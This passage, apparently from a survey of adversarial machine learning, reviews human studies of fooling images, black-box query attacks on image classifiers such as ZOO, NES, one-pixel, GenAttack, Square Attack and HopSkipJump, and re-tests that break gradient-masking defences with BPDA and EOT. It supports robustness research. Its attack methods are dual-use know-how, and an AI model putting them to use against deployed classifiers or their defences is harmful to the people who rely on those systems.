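Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using a colour or a curve to rule out unlikely labels. They took ten of the 48 images and offered four labels for each. AlexNet had labelled each of these images with more than 99% confidence, choosing from 1,000 labels. One group of 100 people chose between AlexNet's label and three random ones, and agreed with AlexNet 49.8% of the time. For another group, the three alternatives shared a visible feature with the image. For example, an image of a glowing orange curve came with "volcano" (AlexNet's answer), "lighter", "missile" and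 "table lamp". Agreement fell to 28.5%, only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

Firestone, who reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues for the journal that published it, objected that the experiment was close to circular, because the researchers had chosen labels they thought fitted the images well and then found that other people agreed. The objection is fair if the experiment is meant to measure typical agreement. But the result does show that the orange curve suggests several objects to people, while AlexNet confidently labels it as one.

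The choice of images also mattered. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved several images for each label, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of five looked most and least like the named object. A new group then labeled the images chosen. Their agreement with the network was well above chance for the most similar images and below chance for the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both. Zhou and Firestone had used images that Nguyen and colleagues displayed in their paper. This kept Zhou and Firestone's own preferences out of the selection, but authors may tend to display images in which readers can see something.

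Another experiment compared all four kinds of evolved image, with people choosing from ten labels each time. They chose the network's label 26% of the time for images evolved against ImageNet networks. For MNIST images, they did so slightly more often than the 10% expected from guessing when the images used the indirect encoding, and at chance when they used the direct encoding. Evolution can therefore produce images whose network label people can't identify better than by guessing, at least for digits.

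Dujmović and colleagues got the same result for ImageNet labels with images they had made by gradient search against AlexNet and ResNet-18. People saw three of these images and had to choose the one that contained a named object. They scored at chance overall, and not significantly better than chance on any single image.

Firestone accepted this result but thought it might reflect the limits of human eyesight. That is plausible, because a gradient attack can succeed with changes too small to see, and people would then have been comparing three patches of what looked like random static. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation for adversarial images in general. The same evolutionary method produced some images that people could match and others that they could not, and networks also fail on objects in odd poses, which people can see clearly.

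The last experiment used the 20 evolved images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. If people and networks relied on the same features, people should find it easier to guess errors shared by so many networks. But people scored below chance when choosing among four options that included similar-looking alternatives. Dujmović and colleagues report that two networks agreed on more than 90% of the labels, while a network and a person agreed on about 10%.

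The 10% figure is hard to reconcile with their other statistics, which imply an average score only a few points below 25%. But even at 20%, people would agree with the networks far less than the networks agree with one another.

### Above-chance agreement and strong agreement

Firestone's review compares the dispute to a test of a diet. Suppose someone says that a diet doesn't work at all, and a trial finds that 95% of dieters lost some weight. The trial refutes the claim even if most of them lost only a pound. It doesn't show that the diet works well, which depends on the average loss.

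Zhou and Firestone set out to refute the claim that the images are "totally unrecognizable", and they succeeded for the images they tested. Even the reanalysis shows average agreement above chance in all eight experiments. According to Firestone, Nguyen himself wrote to say that the phrase "might have been an overstatement". Dujmović and colleagues asked instead whether people and networks classify these images in similar ways, and average agreement of 10% is poor evidence that they do.

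A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the options. Suppose a viewer knows the network's label for a share $q$ of the images and guesses evenly on the rest. With $n$ options, agreement is

$$q + \frac{1-q}{n}$$

The 74.2% agreement with two labels gives $q$ = 48%, but the 10.1% agreement with 48 labels gives $q$ = 8% for the same images, so $q$ can't be the share of images that people recognize. It seems that people can often reject a wrong label but can rarely pick out the right one. Rejecting a wrong label helps a lot when there is only one, and much less when there are 47. Effort may also explain some of the difference, since Firestone notes that people often answered within seconds, too quickly to have read all 48 labels.

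### What a forced choice leaves out

All of these experiments are forced-choice tests, in which viewers must pick one of the given options. Such tests can detect very faint information in an image, because even a slight preference will show up over enough answers. They can't show that anyone would have thought of the label unprompted, and Zhou and Firestone doubt that people easily could. The tests can also understate what people see if viewers avoid names they don't know, as Firestone suspected some did with "lesser panda".

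Zhou and Firestone defend the method by arguing that the network faces a forced choice too. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is a dog. A classifier with a fixed list of labels can't express that difference, so they argue that its answer may mean only that "bagel" fits better than the other labels. This defence explains the choice of label better than the confidence, because AlexNet could have spread its confidence over several labels but put more than 99% on one.

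One alternative is to let viewers reject every label. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, asked 30 people to rate from 0% to 100% how likely it was that each of the ten digits was present in an image, and people could give all ten a zero. The images came from a gradient-based search for inputs that two models classify differently, for example one as a 7 and the other as a 3. A viewer's answer must therefore count against at least one of the models.

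When both models were ordinary classifiers, the images mostly looked meaningless to the researchers, so neither model's answer matched what a person would say. Across the whole set of images, the generative digit classifier of Schott and colleagues predicted people's ratings best. For small colour photographs, the best predictor was a classifier trained partly to model the images themselves. This supports the idea that learning what images normally look like makes a model's answers to strange inputs more like a person's. But other people's ratings predicted a viewer's answers better than any model did, and ordinary classifiers predicted ratings of normal digits better than the generative one did.

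A simpler method is to let viewers answer "cannot tell" instead of forcing them to name something. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, used gradients to push CIFAR-10 photographs far from the originals while the network still gave the correct label. At the largest distance, people named the object 8% of the time and chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time, while the network classified every image correctly.

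This was a pilot with five people, and the figures for the largest distance come from 12 judgements. Viewers did about as badly on photographs with an equal amount of random noise, so the experiment doesn't show that the patterns the network responds to most strongly are harder for people than noise.

### Networks trained to resist small changes

Training a network to withstand adversarial perturbations might make it classify images more as people do than AlexNet, which is old and fragile. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four such networks, two convolutional networks and two transformers, on images found without gradients. They used CMA-ES to search for inputs to BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. Each search varied 130 input numbers and favoured images that one network labelled, say, "lion"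 and another "race car", both with high confidence.

The search produced 1,008 images, all containing object-like shapes. Sixty people chose between the two labels for each image they saw and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They mostly agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other viewers predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time, while the networks predicted it 48.6% to 51.3%.

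The design guaranteed an average of about 50%, because anyone who agrees with one network in a pair disagrees with the other. Individual networks could still have scored above that average, but none did clearly better than the rest. In a simulation where one network classified images as people do, its agreement was about 86% to 88%. The four real networks stayed near 50% even on images where all ten viewers gave the same answer.

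Seventeen other robust networks that played no part in the search give a fairer measure of the typical gap. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy were not significantly closer to people.

These 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. In the earlier experiment, networks agreed with one another 90% of the time, but Dujmović and colleagues had picked images that networks label alike, while Reznik and colleagues searched for images they would label differently.

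### Small perturbations that sway people slightly

Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could detect the tiny changes that make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that such changes do affect people slightly. They made the changes by following the gradients of several networks.

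In the most convincing experiment, people saw two altered copies of the same picture, such as one of an omelette. One copy was perturbed to push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". With no time limit, people chose which copy looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Someone who always chose the more distorted copy would score 50% overall, because they would give the same answer to both questions.

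When each colour value was changed by at most 2 on a 0 to 255 scale, 52% of people's choices were for the copy that the networks favoured. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose that copy 85.3% of the time. If we assume that every answer was either determined by the perturbation or a random guess, the perturbation determined about 4% of people's answers and 71% of the network's.

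The effect on people is small but probably real. It appeared in three experiments with nearly 400 people each, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. Perturbations from both convolutional networks and transformers influenced people, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on one network design. Veerabadran and colleagues think people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

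The question about the omelette was also a forced choice, so a person could pick one copy as more like a cat without seeing a cat in it. When people had to classify a single altered picture, they made few errors, even with changes of up to 16.

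## Experiments that alter a real image using only the model's answers

An attacker can perturb a photograph without the model's gradient by estimating the gradient from queries, or by trying changes and keeping the ones that help. Much of the research on both approaches has focused on reducing the number of queries. Early attacks could need millions per image, while some recent ones typically need fewer than a hundred.

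Those figures come from different tasks, however. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack can produce any of the 999 wrong labels for an ImageNet photograph. The untargeted task is much easier, so it makes little sense to compare their query counts.

### Measuring the gradient one value at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated the gradient in the most direct way. ZOO stands for zeroth order optimization, which means optimization that uses only a function's values and not its slopes. To find the slope for one colour value, the attack queries the model twice, once with that value slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered:

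$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $f$ is the attacker's loss, $e_i$ picks out the $i$-th value and $h$ is 0.0001. If the loss is 2.0003 after raising the value and 1.9999 after lowering it, the slope is 0.0004 / 0.0002, or 2.

A full estimate is slow because an image contains so many values. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, so one estimate needs 299 × 299 × 3 × 2 = 536,406 queries. At 20 milliseconds per query, that takes about three hours, and a targeted attack may need hundreds of steps.

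ZOO therefore estimates only part of the gradient at a time. It picks 128 values at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, updates them and picks another batch. On large images it also searches for the change on a coarse grid, such as 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarges the result to full size. A full gradient estimate on that grid would take 6,144 queries. A coarse grid may contain no successful attack, so the program can move to a finer one when progress stalls. In one example, the attack on a picture of a bagel failed on the coarse grid, but the program used the failed attempt to find the regions that affected the model most and concentrated on them at the next resolution.

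Chen and colleagues also based the loss on the logarithms of the confidences. When a model gives "cat" a confidence of 99.99%, doubling its confidence in "lorry" from 0.0001% to 0.0002% hardly changes the raw numbers but raises the natural logarithm by 0.69. Later attacks used the same method.

### Measuring along random directions

The random-direction estimate described earlier avoids most of this cost by changing every value at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a version of it called natural evolution strategies, or NES. The method considers a cloud of noisy copies of the image and asks how the model's average confidence in the target label $y$ would change if the whole cloud moved. For bell-curve noise $u$ scaled by $\sigma$, the answer is

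$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\big[P(y \mid x + \sigma u)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[u\, P(y \mid x + \sigma u)\big]$$

The right-hand side contains no derivative of the model, only its confidences, so the attacker can approximate it by averaging over queries. Using the noise in opposite pairs makes the average less erratic:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[P(y \mid x + \sigma u_i) - P(y \mid x - \sigma u_i)\big]\, u_i$$

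For example, an image might have only two values, with true slopes of 3 and −1. Along the direction (1, 0.5), the confidence rises at a rate of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and multiplying the direction by this rate gives (2.5, 1.25). Along (−0.5, 1), the rate is −2.5, which gives (1.25, −2.5). The average of the two results is (1.875, −0.625), which points in the same direction as (3, −1).

Two perpendicular directions are enough here because the image has only two values. For an image with 268,203 values, 50 random directions capture very little of the gradient. If the confidence were a weighted sum of the values, a step along the estimate would raise it only about 1.4% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient.

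Ilyas and colleagues used these estimates in PGD to attack Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target label. They let each value change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the photographs with a median of 11,550 queries, about 1/46 of the number needed for one full value-by-value estimate.

Despite its name, NES as used here is a way of estimating gradients. No candidates compete or survive from one step to the next.

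### Evolving a single pixel

Direct search is easier when there are fewer values to choose. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) changes only one pixel, by any amount, so each candidate is just five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. A 32-by-32 picture still has about 17 billion possible changes, too many to try one by one.

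They used differential evolution, which creates each new candidate from three existing ones:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{r1} + 0.5\,(x_{r2} - x_{r3})$$

Suppose the three candidates are at positions (10, 12), (20, 8) and (14, 16). Half the difference between the last two is (3, −4), and adding this to the first puts the new candidate at (13, 8). The same calculation on the candidates' colour values gives its colour. Because step size depends on the differences between candidates, the search takes large steps while the population is spread out and smaller ones as it gathers around a promising pixel.

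The population has 400 candidates, and each new candidate competes only with the one in the same place in the list. A follow-up paper, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018), explains that this pairing keeps the population varied, because one very good candidate can't fill it with its offspring.

The best-known result is that changing one pixel was enough to move 68.36% of CIFAR-10 images to at least one other class. This is the average for three networks on the competition website Kaggle's version of the test set, which contains rotated, blurred and otherwise damaged copies. The figure also counts images that the networks, which were only 85% to 88% accurate, had already misclassified. On correctly classified images from the original CIFAR-10 test set, the success rates were 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4%, which are better estimates of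 how often one pixel can make a correct classification wrong.

Su and colleagues report that changing one pixel could make AlexNet put 16.04% of their ImageNet test images, or about 24 of 150, in at least one other class. AlexNet's average confidence in the new labels was only 22.91%. It is still remarkable that the attack worked at all, since they kept the settings they had used for CIFAR-10 even though the ImageNet images had about 50 times as many pixels.

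Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular label, succeed much less often. On the original CIFAR-10 images, they worked 4% to 6% of the time.

Evolution may not have been essential either. On the Kaggle images, random changes to single pixels succeeded for 49.7%, 41.7% and 15.6% of images on the three networks, compared with 68.7%, 72.9% and 63.5% for evolution. It is unclear from the description of this test whether random search had as many tries as evolution or only 100 per image. If it had only 100, the comparison understates how well random search works.

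### What a single pixel reveals

A one-pixel attack identifies where in an image a classifier is fragile, while a perturbation that changes every pixel slightly can show only that the classifier is fragile.

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, took successful attacks on CIFAR-10 images and moved each change to a different pixel, keeping all else the same. Moved to a random pixel, the change still fooled LeNet 4.9% of the time and ResNet 3.1%. Moved to one of the eight neighbouring pixels, it fooled LeNet 33.1% of the time and ResNet 31.3%. These last two rates are very close, although the original attack was far more successful on LeNet (59%) than on ResNet (33%).

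Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are receptive fields, the small patches of the image that units in a convolutional network respond to. Neighbouring pixels fall in mostly the same patches, so changing either one should have much the same effect. The results fit this explanation, but the position of the object may explain them more simply. Successful attacks were concentrated near the centre of the image, where the object usually is, so a neighbouring pixel is probably on the object too, while a random one is often in the background. Moving the change to random pixels on the same object would help separate the two explanations.

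They also traced how the change spreads through ResNet. It starts at one point and grows with each layer until it affects a large part of the last one. But the changes from many failed attacks spread just as far, so a wide spread is a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed. In one failed attack, the network's confidence in the right answer fell from 99% to 52%, and in another, it fell only from 100% to 99%.

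One theory is that natural images are easy to perturb because small effects add up over many pixels. Su and colleagues suggest, based on one-pixel attacks, that this accumulation may not be needed to explain the vulnerability. The attacks don't support a much stronger conclusion, because the change to the single pixel isn't small.

On the Kaggle images, the altered pixel changed by an average of 123 to 145 levels out of 255 in each colour. This is an L2 distance of roughly 0.9, about half that of changing every value in the image by 8/255. Many tiny effects can explain why small changes across the whole image fool a model, but a single-pixel attack can work through a few large effects.

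A network's robust accuracy under an L-infinity limit also provides almost no information about its resistance to such attacks, because a limit of 8/255 rules out nearly all of them.

Spreading the change over a few more pixels makes it less noticeable. In the follow-up paper, Su and colleagues changed five pixels and penalized large changes. They changed the predicted labels of 61% to 78% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network, while shifting each colour value in those pixels by only about 15 to 23 levels.

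### Evolving a change to the whole image

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, applied a genetic algorithm to every pixel at once. For small images it works like this:

1. Make six copies of the photograph and add different random noise to each, within the permitted limit.
2. Query the model on each copy. Its fitness is the logarithm of its confidence in the target label minus the logarithm of its total confidence in all the others.
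3. If the fittest copy gets the target label, stop. Otherwise, keep that copy unchanged.
4. To replace each of the other five, draw two parents at random, favouring fitter ones.
5. Build a child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other (crossover).
6. Add random noise to about 5% of the child's values (mutation).
7. Clip any value that exceeds the limit, and return to step 2.

In step 4, a copy's chance of selection is proportional to $e^{F/\tau}$, where $F$ is its fitness and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. With a temperature of 1, a copy for which the model gives the target 2% confidence is about twice as likely to become a parent as one for which it gives 1%.

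The printed formula for step 5 gives each parent a share equal to its fitness divided by the sum of both parents' fitness. Fitness is negative whenever confidence in the target is below 50%, so the formula would then favour the weaker parent. The program presumably calculates the shares differently.

Alzantot and colleagues ran GenAttack and ZOO on the same models with random target labels. The query counts are medians over successful attacks.

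| Dataset | ZOO: success | ZOO: queries | GenAttack: success | GenAttack: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 2,118,222 | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 | 96.5% | 804 |
| ImageNet | 18% | 2,611,456 | 100% | 11,081 |

They report that GenAttack needed 2,126 times fewer queries on MNIST, 2,568 times fewer on CIFAR-10 and 237 times fewer on ImageNet.

These ratios overstate evolution's advantage. ZOO tries to minimize the L2 size of the change, whereas GenAttack only has to stay within an L-infinity limit, which is usually easier. NES, which estimates gradients but works within the same kind of limit, needed about as many queries as GenAttack. Alzantot and colleagues list NES at 14,737 queries and claim that GenAttack needs 25% fewer, but the median in Ilyas and colleagues' own paper is 11,550, which would reduce the difference to 4%. The two papers used different images,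 so a difference that small is weak evidence that GenAttack needs fewer queries.

Much of GenAttack's efficiency on ImageNet also came from two additions to the basic algorithm. One evolves the noise on a coarser grid and then enlarges it, much as ZOO does. The other makes mutations rarer and smaller whenever the search stops improving. Without these additions, GenAttack needed 97,493 queries, more than eight times as many as NES.

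### Random squares

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues published in 2020, refines a single altered image, without a population or crossover. It starts by covering the photograph with faint vertical stripes. At each step it picks a random square, shifts the colours inside it up or down as far as the limit allows, and queries the model. It keeps the change if the true label's lead shrinks. The squares get smaller as the attack goes on.

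*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* compares this attack with two other untargeted attacks, SimBA and RIBA. SimBA adds or subtracts one randomly chosen pattern at a time and keeps the changes that help. RIBA, the paper's own method, trains a small network during the attack to predict how well a perturbation will work, and uses the predictions to choose the next one. Each attack could make at most 10,000 queries per image, and the query counts cover only successful attacks.

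| Model and limit | Attack | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet, 0.05 | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, 0.05 | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
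| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

Square Attack's median on Inception-v3 is only 31 queries. Its opening stripes are probably a large part of the reason, since such a short attack has little time to search. The paper attributes the higher median on ViT-B/16 to the stripes being suited to convolutional networks, as Square Attack is older than vision transformers.

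RIBA beat Square Attack most clearly on the ResNet-18, but its developers had tuned its settings on that model, while Square Attack ran with its published settings. RIBA did better on hard images, though. On the 5% of photographs that were hardest for each attack on Inception-v3, the median was 1,484 queries for RIBA and 2,442 for Square Attack.

Both methods score a change by its effect on the model's confidences, and the formula for the score greatly affects how many queries an attack needs. When the developers removed the logarithm from RIBA's score, the attack's average on CIFAR-10 rose from 107 queries to 579.

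They also tried RIBA on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist perturbations. It fooled the network on 18 of 100 images, as many as PGD did with full access to the gradient.

### Working from labels alone

Label-only attacks generally start, as the Boundary Attack does, from an image that already has the wrong label and move it towards the original.

Ilyas and colleagues first developed this approach for a model that returns its top label and its confidence in that label. Their attack starts from a real picture of the target class, such as a lorry. It then alternates between moving the picture as close to the photograph of the cat as it can while keeping the label "lorry", and using NES to raise the confidence in "lorry" so that the picture can move closer again.

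When the model gives no confidence, the attack instead measures how stable the image's label is under random noise. It adds noise to many copies of the image and counts how many the model still labels a lorry. If 30 out of 50 keep the label, the score is 0.6. The attack then treats this score as a confidence and estimates its gradient. This works, but each score requires many queries instead of one.

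The table compares targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a limit of about 0.05.

| Attack | What the model returns | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | All confidences | 18% | 2,611,456 |
| NES | All confidences | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| GenAttack | All confidences | 100% | 11,081 |
| NES with a moving start | Top label and its confidence | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| NES with noisy copies | Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

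Hiding the confidences made the attack take more than 200 times as many queries but stopped it on only one image in ten. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, which Ilyas and colleagues quote as one commercial service's price, an attack would cost about $28 with all the confidences and about $6,500 with labels alone.

The Boundary Attack takes random steps without estimating a gradient. It is slow because it learns from each query only whether the latest step kept the wrong label. Alzantot and colleagues report that it needs about 72 times as many queries as GenAttack on an undefended ImageNet model, which would be around 800,000.

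HopSkipJump, which Jianbo Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, gets more out of the same answers. It repeats three steps:

1. Use a binary search to find a point on the line between the misclassified image and the original where the label changes. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the point to within a thousandth of the starting distance.
2. At that point, test many small random changes $u_i$. Record $\phi_i = 1$ if the label is still wrong and $\phi_i = -1$ if it is right, and average the products $\phi_i u_i$.
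3. Move in the direction of that average, further into the region with the wrong label, and return to step 1.

Suppose the boundary is a vertical line with the wrong label on its right. The changes (1, 0.5) and (0.6, −0.9) keep the wrong label, while (−0.8, 0.3) and (−1, 0.2) lose it. Reversing the last two and averaging all four gives about (0.85, −0.23), which points mostly to the right, away from the boundary.

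The average estimates the gradient's direction without using the model's confidence scores. This works only close to the boundary, because anywhere else all the small changes would produce the same label and the average would be close to zero.

An attacker can also save queries by choosing a better starting point. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) combines transfer and query attacks by starting the search from an image made on a substitute model. This works with any search method, whether the target returns confidences or only labels.

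### Evolution against simpler searches

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* reports that attacks applying standard heuristic optimizers directly needed more queries than attacks that estimate gradients, while several newer attacks that also avoid gradient estimation, but were designed for the purpose, needed significantly fewer. Results from 2026 fit the same pattern.

In *MoCo-EA*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a conventional evolutionary algorithm as a baseline. Against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, it succeeded 93.3% of the time and averaged 12,329 queries. Square Attack averaged 147 queries with the same type of network, dataset and limit. The comparison is rough because different teams trained the two networks and Kim and colleagues included failed attacks in their average, but these differences seem unlikely to explain an 84-fold gap.

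Crossover seems to be part of the problem. Kim and colleagues argue that taking each pixel value at random from one of two parents breaks up the patterns that made the parents effective. They replaced this step with one that joins the parents by a curve and uses the model's gradient to bend it towards stronger perturbations. The average number of queries fell to 628 on CIFAR-10 and from 16,446 to 375 on ImageNet, and every attack succeeded. However, this version needs white-box access, and the query counts leave out the backward passes that compute the gradient. An attacker with that access could run PGD instead, for which Kim and colleagues used 40 steps elsewhere in the paper.

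It may also matter that estimating a gradient has only a modest advantage over trying random changes one at a time. Suppose again that the score is a weighted sum, and that an attacker tests 50 random directions. Averaging them, as NES does, gives a step about 7.1 times as effective as a single random step of the same length. Moving along each direction in turn, forwards or backwards depending on which helps, is about 5.6 times as effective over the same total distance and takes no more queries. If skipping the estimate loses so little, the choice of changes to try matters more. Solid squares probably work well on convolutional networks because these networks combine neighbouring pixels, so independent noise in each pixel tends to cancel out.

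Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested seven general-purpose optimizers, including a classical evolutionary algorithm and four kinds of differential evolution. "Large-scale" refers to the number of values each attack had to search. Judging by the success rates, the tests used only about 77 images from CIFAR-10 and 20 from ImageNet. Each run could test up to 250,000 candidates, with 500 in each of 500 rounds.

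With a limit of 0.01, the optimizers failed on almost every CIFAR-10 image and every ImageNet image. The best optimizer at 0.1 succeeded on 82% of CIFAR-10 images and 90% of ImageNet images, and the best at 0.2 succeeded on 97% and 100%. Zarzecki and Arabas used default settings throughout and did not test plain random search or Square Attack, which fooled Inception-v3 on 99.6% of photographs with a limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries.

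When the objective had no penalty for large changes, every success on CIFAR-10 came at a recorded count of 1. The paper calls this a number of queries, though it is more likely a number of rounds. Either way, the optimizers never fooled the network after the start of the search, so random noise may have produced all the successes. Adding a small penalty raised the evolutionary algorithm's success rate at the 0.2 limit from 57% to 97%, with some successes coming in later rounds.

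Zarzecki and Arabas also argue that the problem has many local optima, because a simple local search found different perturbations each time they ran it. This is weak evidence, because a search that changes random pixels until it crosses the boundary between two labels would cross at a different place each time even if the boundary were flat.

Choosing queries more carefully can still improve an attack. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) fits a statistical model to all the answers so far and uses it to infer the gradient and how uncertain each part of it is. The attack uses some queries where they will reduce that uncertainty most, then moves in the direction with the largest expected improvement. Earlier methods of this kind chose the direction most likely to bring any improvement, which ignores how large the improvement would be. Two directions can both have a 97.7% chance of helping even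 when the expected improvement from one is ten times as large.

GRAPE needed an average of 216 queries on MNIST and 341 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,971 and 3,222 for random search. These averages come from only ten runs, and the perturbation limits were large, at 0.3 for MNIST and 0.2 for CIFAR-10. This random search was also a weak baseline. Square Attack, another random search, averaged 147 queries on CIFAR-10 with a limit less than a sixth as large.

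## Re-tests of defences that hide the gradient

Attacks that use only a model's outputs also help test defences, because they can expose gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradient but does not remove the adversarial examples.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner trace the term "gradient masking" to a 2017 paper by Papernot and colleagues. They also cite a 2018 paper by Tramèr and colleagues on networks that learn to mask their gradients during training, for instance by making them point in the wrong direction.

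*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) gives a clear example of learned masking. Gomes attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained on images altered by the one-step sign method. Under attack by that same method, the network classified 77% of test images correctly, compared with 71% of unaltered images. Under PGD with the same limit of 8/255, it classified every image incorrectly.

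### How a defence can spoil the gradient

Athalye and colleagues describe three kinds of masking that come from a defence's design:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, either because the defence includes an operation with no usable slope, such as rounding, or because of numerical errors.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from run to run because the defence acts at random. A gradient from one run is then a poor guide to the next.
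- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when a defence runs a network many times in a row. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the layers together. A hundred factors of 0.5 give about $10^{-30}$, and a hundred factors of 1.5 give about $4 \times 10^{17}$.

Rounding is the easiest case to work through. Suppose a defence rounds a pixel's brightness $x$, which runs from 0 to 1, down to a multiple of 0.125 before the classifier receives it. Suppose also that the score for "lorry" simply equals the rounded brightness:

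$$s(x) = \frac{\lfloor 8x \rfloor}{8}$$

The graph of this score is a staircase with steps 0.125 wide. At $x = 0.30$ the score is 0.25, and a tiny change in either direction leaves it there, so the slope is zero. The slope is also zero everywhere else, except at the edges of the steps, where it doesn't exist. Backpropagation therefore gives the attacker no sign that the pixel has an effect, although brightening it enough raises the score.

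The points 0.20 and 0.40 are 0.2 apart and have scores of 0.125 and 0.375, which gives an estimated slope of 0.25 / 0.2 = 1.25. Because 0.2 is wider than a step, two points this far apart always lie on different steps. The estimate is either 0.625 or 1.25, depending on where the points fall, and it averages 1, the slope of the staircase as a whole. An attacker who compares outputs at points farther apart than the width of a step therefore always learns the right direction.

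### Repairing the gradient

An attacker with white-box access can often still use gradients, because knowing how a defence works makes it possible to differentiate it approximately. Athalye and colleagues used three methods to recover usable gradients.

For shattered gradients, they ran the defence normally in the forward direction and replaced it with something smoother in the backward pass. Many defences clean up the image with some operation $g$ and pass the result to an ordinary classifier $f$. Since the cleaned image looks much like the original, the attacker can pretend in the backward pass that $g$ did nothing:

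$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u) \quad \text{at } u = g(x)$$

In the staircase example, this replaces the slope of zero with a slope of one. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. Athalye and colleagues call the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.

For stochastic gradients, they averaged the gradient over many random runs of the defence, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). The average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average output, which is what the attacker wants to change. For vanishing and exploding gradients, they proposed searching over a different set of variables $z$, chosen so that the defence leaves the image $h(z)$ unchanged. The attacker can then skip the defence when calculating the gradient.

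Athalye and colleagues tried these repairs on the defences in nine papers accepted by the ICLR conference in 2018. All nine papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers but gave no mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masking, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly. The table shows four of the six.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in earlier attacks | Accuracy after the re-test |
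|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations (such as rebuilding the picture from clean patches) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards what a generative model finds likely) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The developers of random resizing had dismissed a stronger attack, over many more random patterns, as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues made it practical by averaging over random draws. They reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

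Masking can make a network less robust, as happened with thermometer encoding. Its developers combined it with adversarial training (training on perturbed images) and reported 80% robust accuracy. In the re-test, accuracy fell to 30%, below the about 50% that adversarial training keeps without the encoding. The network probably never learned to resist strong attacks because its developers could only run a weak one through the encoding during training.

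Athalye and colleagues partly broke one defence, Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the nearest one a generator can produce. Their attack succeeded on 45% of MNIST digits. They also made adversarial digits that the generator could produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave these digits unchanged, so Defense-GAN's remaining robustness came from its failure to find the nearest image.

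One of the six completely broken defences was a detector of adversarial examples. Breaking it did not require repairing the gradient, because it missed high-confidence adversarial examples made by an attacker who did not take the detector into account.

Both papers that did not rely on masking used forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, as they had claimed. The other seven papers did rely on masking, but nine papers from one conference are too small and specific a sample to estimate how common masking was in general. Still, these papers had passed peer review at a leading conference, and most had reported tests against gradient attacks.

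### Measuring robustness without the gradient

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached similar conclusions at about the same time, partly by avoiding the gradient. They defined a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between how robust the model looks under that attack and how robust it really is. In terms of accuracy,

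$$\text{obscurity} = \text{accuracy under the attack} - \text{true robust accuracy}$$

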